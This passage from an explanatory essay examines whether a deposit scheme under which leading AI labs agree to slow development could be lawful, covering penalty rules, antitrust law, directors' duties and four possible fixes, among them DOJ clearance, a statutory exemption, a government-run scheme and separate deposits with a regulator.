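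Calling the money a deposit doesn't avoid the problem. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), a buyer of land in Jamaica paid a 25 per cent deposit and then missed the deadline for the balance. The Privy Council ruled that the seller couldn't keep the deposit, because the customary rate was 10 per cent and the seller had not justified asking for more. The firms could instead describe the initial payment as a fee and the refund as a bonus for passing the tests. Careful drafting of this kind might work in Britain, where the rule applies only to the consequences of a breach, but courts in both countries look at substance as well as wording.

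### What happens if the agreement is unlawful?

Choosing British contract law would not make an agreement enforceable if it broke competition law. American courts won't enforce a restraint that the Sherman Act forbids, and Article 101 voids any agreement it prohibits. The firm that cheats would then have the most to gain from pointing out that the agreement was illegal.

Escrow helps a little, because the custodian already holds the money and can pay it out without a court's help. But a cautious bank facing two rival claims would probably ask a court to decide. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that a court would return any forfeited deposit because the agreement was unlawful, the required deposit would double from 7.3 to about 14.5 billion dollars, assuming a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

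The custodian could also be punished for its part in the scheme. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and handled information for cartels of chemical makers without selling any chemicals. The European Commission fined it 348,000 euros, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. A bank or assessor would therefore want legal clearance before accepting the job.

### Directors' duties to shareholders

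Shareholders might object if a board locked up billions of dollars to slow the company down. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, courts usually defer to informed directors who act in good faith. A board could therefore defend a deposit by showing that it expected the company to earn R instead of P. This would be harder for the $91 billion deposit than for the $3.6 billion one, and the board would have to record how it weighed the risk of wrongful forfeiture. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the people it affects, so they have more freedom than Alphabet's directors. But neither kind of board may knowingly break the law, whether for profit or for safety, so antitrust clearance matters to directors personally. Clubic reports that OpenAI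 and Anthropic both filed confidentially in the summer of 2026 to sell shares to the public. Doing so would give them many more shareholders who could sue.

### Four ways to make the agreement lawful

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even mistaken fear of antitrust action can deter useful cooperation. Deposits must also withstand private lawsuits and the penalty rule, so reassurance about antitrust is not enough. The table compares four possible solutions in the United States.

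| Solution | Who could still challenge it? | Does it solve the penalty problem? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or clearance | Subscribers, rivals and states | No | Officials open to discussion |
| Statutory exemption | Foreign authorities, and anyone the statute doesn't exclude | Only if the statute says so | Sought in Congress, with strong opposition |
| Government-run scheme | Mainly developers disputing a forfeiture | Yes, for the most part | Bills would give the government other powers |
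| Separate deposits with a regulator | Subscribers who suspect a hidden agreement | Only if a statute sets the forfeiture | No known scheme |

**Guidance or clearance** is the quickest route. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its antitrust division, said in September that any leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

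A deposit-backed slowdown goes well beyond sharing threat data, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared.

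An agency's view may persuade courts, but it does not bind them or private plaintiffs. Informal encouragement carries even less weight. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' price-fixing did not give the companies immunity. A friendly remark from Woodward or a signing ceremony at the White House would not protect AI developers either.

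**A statutory exemption** could bind the courts. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That would let rivals discuss a deposit scheme but might not let them carry it out. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Altman had said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety.

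*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill at the beginning of December, and the publicly reported disputes concerned chip exports.

Antitrust officials from both parties have opposed an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing law was sufficient. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". Established companies do have something to gain, since an agreement that delayed new models could also protect their profits from current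 ones. Limiting the exemption to named tests, with a fixed end date and open membership, would reduce that danger.

The president may already have a narrower tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires them, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. An agreement to slow AI would stretch a law meant mostly to increase supply, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

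**A government-run scheme** would do the most to solve the legal problems. Developers don't violate the Sherman Act by obeying a law that requires deposits, and they may lobby for one together. Even the subscribers who sued say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A statute could also set the size of the forfeiture, so the contract rule on penalties would not apply. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines might still limit how much the government could take for a minor breach.

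The proposals in Congress rely on other kinds of enforcement. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers to show they were taking reasonable care and having government auditors test their products. Trump suggested at the time that he wouldn't sign new rules.

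The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Those audits could supply the evidence that a deposit scheme needs. Requiring deposits would take another provision, similar to the law that makes coal companies post security before they mine.

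**Separate deposits** might need the least new law. Each developer would give a regulator a deposit and promise to finish its tests, without consulting its rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that makes this commitment on its own doesn't violate it. The regulator would still need legal authority to hold the money and a forfeiture rule that a court would enforce.

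The weakness is that a developer acting alone can't make its deposit depend on what its rivals do. A's deposit restrains only A, so each firm does better by refusing to pay, whether or not its rival pays.

A regulator could solve this by announcing that it would return every deposit unless all the leading developers had paid by a certain date, but that condition brings back the antitrust risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator had sent film distributors the same letter, which named all the recipients and asked for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had agreed with each other, because each knew that the plan depended on the others taking part and went along with it. Developers that accepted a regulator's all-or-nothing offer could face the same argument unless Congress had authorised the offer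 or made the deposits compulsory.
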